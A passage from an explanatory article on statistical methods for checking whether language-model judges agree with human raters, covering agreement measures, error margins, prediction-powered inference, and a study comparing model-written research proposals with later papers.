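Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the person's preferred output higher. It depends heavily on whether the developer chose clear pairs or close ones, and it doesn't test the cut-off.

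Rank correlation compares two complete orderings and gives little weight to the top of the list. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 outputs exactly as people do, except that it moves the ten best down by 100 places. Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.999, but the model's top ten includes none of the people's top ten. A developer who uses only the top of the ranking should measure how many of people's top choices appear there.

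Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa values are hard to compare between collections with different shares of interesting outputs, because kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model each call 10% of outputs interesting, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. If each calls half the outputs interesting, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% gives a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can mean that the model ranks outputs badly or only that its cut-off differs from the person's.

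Comparing the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of human ratings shows whether the model reproduces human disagreement. But a model could match the overall spread by drawing ratings at random from the human distribution, without predicting which outputs people like. Developers should therefore compare the spreads separately for each output, and also report how closely the model's ranking of outputs matches people's.

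### Comparing a model with a person

A developer has to compare all of these figures with a human ceiling measured against the same target. If the model is scored against an average of many raters and people are scored against a noisier target, the ceiling will be too low, as with the split-half figure for contest mathematics problems.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model fairly with human raters by leaving out one rater at a time. It measures how closely the left-out rater and the model each match the remaining raters' answers. The model's advantage probability is the share of outputs on which it does at least as well as the left-out rater, averaged over the raters.

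A model can reach the highest possible value, 1, by predicting the average rating. Suppose three people rate an output 3, 5 and 7, and the model answers 5. When the person who answered 3 is left out, the model's root mean square error against the remaining ratings, 5 and 7, is 1.4 points, and the left-out person's is 3.2. The errors are the same when the person who answered 7 is left out. When the person who answered 5 is left out, the model and that person tie, which also counts in the model's favour.

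The average rating always has the smallest total squared distance from all the ratings. For yes-or-no and other categorical labels, the majority answer agrees with the most people. A model can therefore exceed the human level just by learning people's typical answer.

The advantage probability can also be high for a model that ranks poorly. On ratings of machine-written summaries, Mistral-v3's scores correlated with people's at only 0.12, the lowest of six models, but it had the highest advantage probability, 0.62. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, and an advantage probability of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. When most ratings are the same, a model that usually gives the common rating will often be as close to the other raters as a person is.

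### How much could be chance?

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

TASTE's top score is 60% on 92 pairs, which gives the ten-point margin mentioned earlier. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs.

The margin is wider when the same proposal appears in several pairs, because a model that misjudges the proposal may get all of those pairs wrong. Suppose the 92 pairs formed groups of four that shared a proposal, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would rise by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, and the margin would grow to about 13 points. A developer can estimate the effect by repeatedly resampling proposals instead of pairs and recording how much the accuracy changes. When a few raters supply most of the labels, the developer needs to resample raters in the same way.

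Picking the best of many models also biases its score upward. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. TASTE tested 19 models, so its top score alone is weak evidence that any of them shares the researchers' taste. Real models make similar mistakes, so the best score expected from guessing is lower than 60%. The best model also improved with more reasoning in both test formats, which is some evidence of real skill. Testing only the best model on a second set of pairs would give stronger evidence.

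A comparison between two models should use the pairs on which they differ. Suppose one model is right on 55 of 92 pairs and the other on 48, and that the first alone is right on 17 pairs and the second alone on 10. The seven-pair lead comes from those 27 pairs, and two equally good models would split them at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The estimate that researchers would score 77% also has a margin of error, so a developer should not treat it as a fixed benchmark.

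### Combining a few human labels with many machine ones

A model can score every output, but its mistakes may all lean the same way. People make more trustworthy judgements but can label only a few outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the human labels to correct the model's average:

estimate = mean model score on all outputs + mean (human label − model score) on labelled outputs

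Suppose a model classifies 30% of 10,000 outputs as interesting. People label a random sample of 200 of these outputs and find 46 interesting (23%), while the model classifies 62 of the same 200 as interesting (31%). The people's rate is 8 percentage points lower than the model's, so the estimated share of all 10,000 outputs that people would find interesting is 30% − 8% = 22%.

The 95% margin of error is

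1.96 × √(variance of (model − human)/n + variance of model scores/N)

with n labelled outputs and N others. The first term usually dominates because n is small. If the model called 24 outputs interesting that people did not, and missed eight that people found interesting, it agreed with people on 84% of the labelled outputs. The margin is then 5.5 points, hardly better than the 5.8 points from the 200 human labels alone.

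With a worse model, the combined estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that depends on how well the model predicts the labels:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean model score on all outputs − mean model score on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the earlier estimate, and with λ = 0 it does not use the model. In the example, the best λ is about 0.54 and the margin falls to 4.6 points. The 200 labels then give an estimate as precise as about 315 labels would without the model.

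In their basic form, these methods require the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs that the estimate covers, so labels on published theorems cannot correct a model's scores on machine-written ones. The model must also not have been trained on the labels used to correct it, because its errors on those would look too small. A developer with one small set of labels could train on part of it and keep the rest for the correction. The method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) makes fuller use of the set and consistently gives more precise results than such a split.

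Another approach models the judge's error rates directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's answers as the truth, and builds its rates of true and false approvals into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is

true share = (share approved − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate)

With the ordinary SoundnessBench prompt, judges approved an average of 91.8% of strong proposals and 74% of weak ones. If a judge with those rates approved 80% of a set of proposals, the estimated share of strong proposals would be (0.80 − 0.74)/(0.918 − 0.74), or 34%. If the false approval rate were 70% instead of 74%, the estimate would be 46%. When a judge approves weak outputs nearly as often as strong ones, even a small error in these rates changes the estimate a lot.

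### How many labels a judge can save

With a well-chosen λ and many unlabelled outputs, human labels go further by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human labels. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it to a tenth requires 0.95. A model with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of them.

For yes-or-no judgements, this formula implies a limit on how much a judge can help when interesting outputs are rare. Suppose people find 10% of outputs interesting, so that always answering "dull" would be right 90% of the time. A judge with the same accuracy helps most if it catches every interesting output and wrongly approves an equal number of dull ones. Its r² is then 0.44, which makes 100 labels worth 180.

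More generally, if the more common answer has a share p and the judge's accuracy is between 50% and p, the factor is at most 2p, so such a judge can never save more than half the labels. This limit applies to estimating the overall share of interesting outputs, and a judge more accurate than p can exceed it. In the same example, a judge that was 95% accurate and made the same kind of mistakes would make 100 labels as useful as about 270.

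### When a model can replace a rater

A developer may want to go further and use the model's labels in place of another person's. Calderon and colleagues propose a test for this decision, which needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs:

1. Leave out one rater and record, for each output, whether that rater or the model is closer to the remaining raters.
2. Test whether the model does worse than the left-out rater by less than an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of machine labels.
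3. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
4. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, the rater is closer on 25, the model is closer on 20 and they tie on 55, so the rater is ahead by five points. With ε = 0.2, the value suggested for replacing experts, the model passes (p = 0.014, before the correction). With ε = 0.1, the value for paid online workers, it fails (p = 0.23). A model that passes is therefore good enough given its cost, but may still be slightly worse than the rater.

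At least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets tested, but some passes depended on adding worked examples to the prompt. Models seldom pass when raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to establish whether the model or a human rater is closer to the other raters.

This test needs the same people to label many of the same outputs, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three labels falls. The model passes if the fall is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.30, disagreement is 0.70, so the fall must be reliably smaller than 0.07. About 100 outputs were often enough.

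With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. One dataset, a set of small photographs to classify, had correct answers as well as human labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt pairs that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate pairs did.

The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. A random judge makes two of the three pairs of labels uninformative, so agreement drops to about a third. If human agreement was only 0.10, it falls by about 0.07, which is less than the allowance of 0.09, so the random judge would pass. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when it is 0.2 or above. Agreement is below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between machine-generated outputs,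 and in the study of interesting tweets.

A model can also pass without representing everyone. In another simulation, a model that followed the larger of two groups and ignored the smaller one passed easily. If the groups are known, a developer can run the test within each. Otherwise, the developer can use a stricter version that also rejects models that raise agreement too much, because such models hide some of the variety in people's opinions.

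### Comparing proposals with later research

A developer can wait to see what people choose instead of recruiting raters. Gangloff did this for existing theorems by testing on later selections. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to proposals written by language models. They gave the models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared the resulting proposals with papers from January to August 2026. The study covers more than 90,000 proposals and 11,566 papers in machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research.

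Each of six models worked as an agent that could search the earlier literature, take notes and revise a draft over at most 20 steps. There were four conditions. The agents had only the definition of the area in one, an assigned topic in another, and a list of the area's common tasks and methods in a third. In the fourth, they had a topic and could read proposals from an earlier round. The main results use 300 proposals for each combination of model, area and condition.

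Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with the papers in two ways. First, they measured the overlap between reference lists as the number of shared references divided by the number of distinct references across both lists. They then paired each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal. Second, they used a language model to summarise each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They used another model to compare each 2026 paper with its five most similar proposals and mark which parts matched.

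Rarer matches counted for more. A match on a given part of a paper had a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that matched another 2026 paper on that part. Among machine learning systems papers, 43% shared a motivation with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so a match on approach counted almost four times as much.

To set a human level, the team applied the same measures to the 2026 papers, comparing each with the others. The models averaged about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas. The table shows how many 2026 papers in machine learning systems had a match on each part. The two models worked on assigned topics and could read earlier proposals.

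| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The agents' choice of topics is not the main cause of the gap. In automated research, the task labels in DeepSeek's proposals under the same condition accounted for about 95% of task-label use in 2026 papers, and the method labels for 91% of method-label use, but combinations of the two accounted for only half. For example, one 2026 paper reduced the overhead of moving parts of a large model in and out of memory by retraining the component that chooses which parts to use. A proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need.

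Remembering the 2026 papers does not seem to have helped the models either. The two models trained before 2026 matched 3.1% of ideas on average, compared with 1.7% for the four newer models.

The comparison with the human level is not entirely fair. People writing 2026 papers could read one another's early work and continue their own projects, while the agents saw nothing after 2025. There were also 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area but only 300 proposals, so a paper had more possible matches among other papers than among the proposals. The team tested the effect of this difference by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals does not explain most of the gap.

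The matching judge adds further uncertainty. It found the same overall idea in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons between proposals and papers, so a random audit would have contained almost no matches. The team instead chose 40 pairs with roughly equal numbers of matches and non-matches on each part. The judge agreed with the majority of three people on 87.5% of pairs for problem and for approach, 72.5% for research plan and 70% for motivation. As with the borderline rejects, these results need reweighting before they describe ordinary pairs, where real matches are so rare that even a few false ones could make up a large part of the total.

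### Is it a mistake to differ from what people did?

A proposal that no 2026 paper resembles could be a poor idea or a good one that nobody has pursued. To find out which is more common, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other group. Each document got two reviews, and the table gives average scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

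| Documents | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The team concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions and not overlooked opportunities, but the evidence is thin. Matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points overall, and by 7.6 points on expected success. If individual reviews had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 7.6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points.

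The comparison between proposals and papers has other problems. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the blinding largely failed for the proposals. They also read each document's abstract. A paper's abstract normally reports results from an approach that has already worked, which makes success look more likely than it does for a proposal with no results to report.

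The differences between models are another reason not to use matching as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it got the highest rating of the six, 46.9. Reviewers rated its proposals above the papers on soundness and contribution, but below them on feasibility and expected success. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues accept that a low match does not by itself mean low quality, and describe their benchmark as a test of whether models can predict what a community will choose.

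Someone who wants to forecast next year's papers needs a model that follows the field, including its fashions, so a mismatch with what people publish is an error. Someone looking for neglected ideas needs a different test, because published papers are also positive-unlabelled data, in which an unpublished idea is unlabelled rather than known to be uninteresting. Papers written by people also rarely share an approach with one another.

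The most direct test would be to carry out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals and have people judge the results blind. An easier test would be to keep the unmatched proposals and compare them with papers from 2027 and 2028. If researchers later take up many more of them than of a random set of similar proposals, some of the apparent errors were good ideas that came early.
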